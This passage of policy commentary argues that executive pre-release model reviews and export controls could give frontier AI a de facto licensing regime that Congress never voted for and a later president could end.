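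Congress might also never have to decide. If the administration keeps reviewing models before release and using export controls to block some of them, many members may see less need for a law, and companies may prefer negotiating with officials to a new statute. Frontier AI would then have a form of licensing that no coalition in Congress had voted for, and the next president could end it without Congress's approval.
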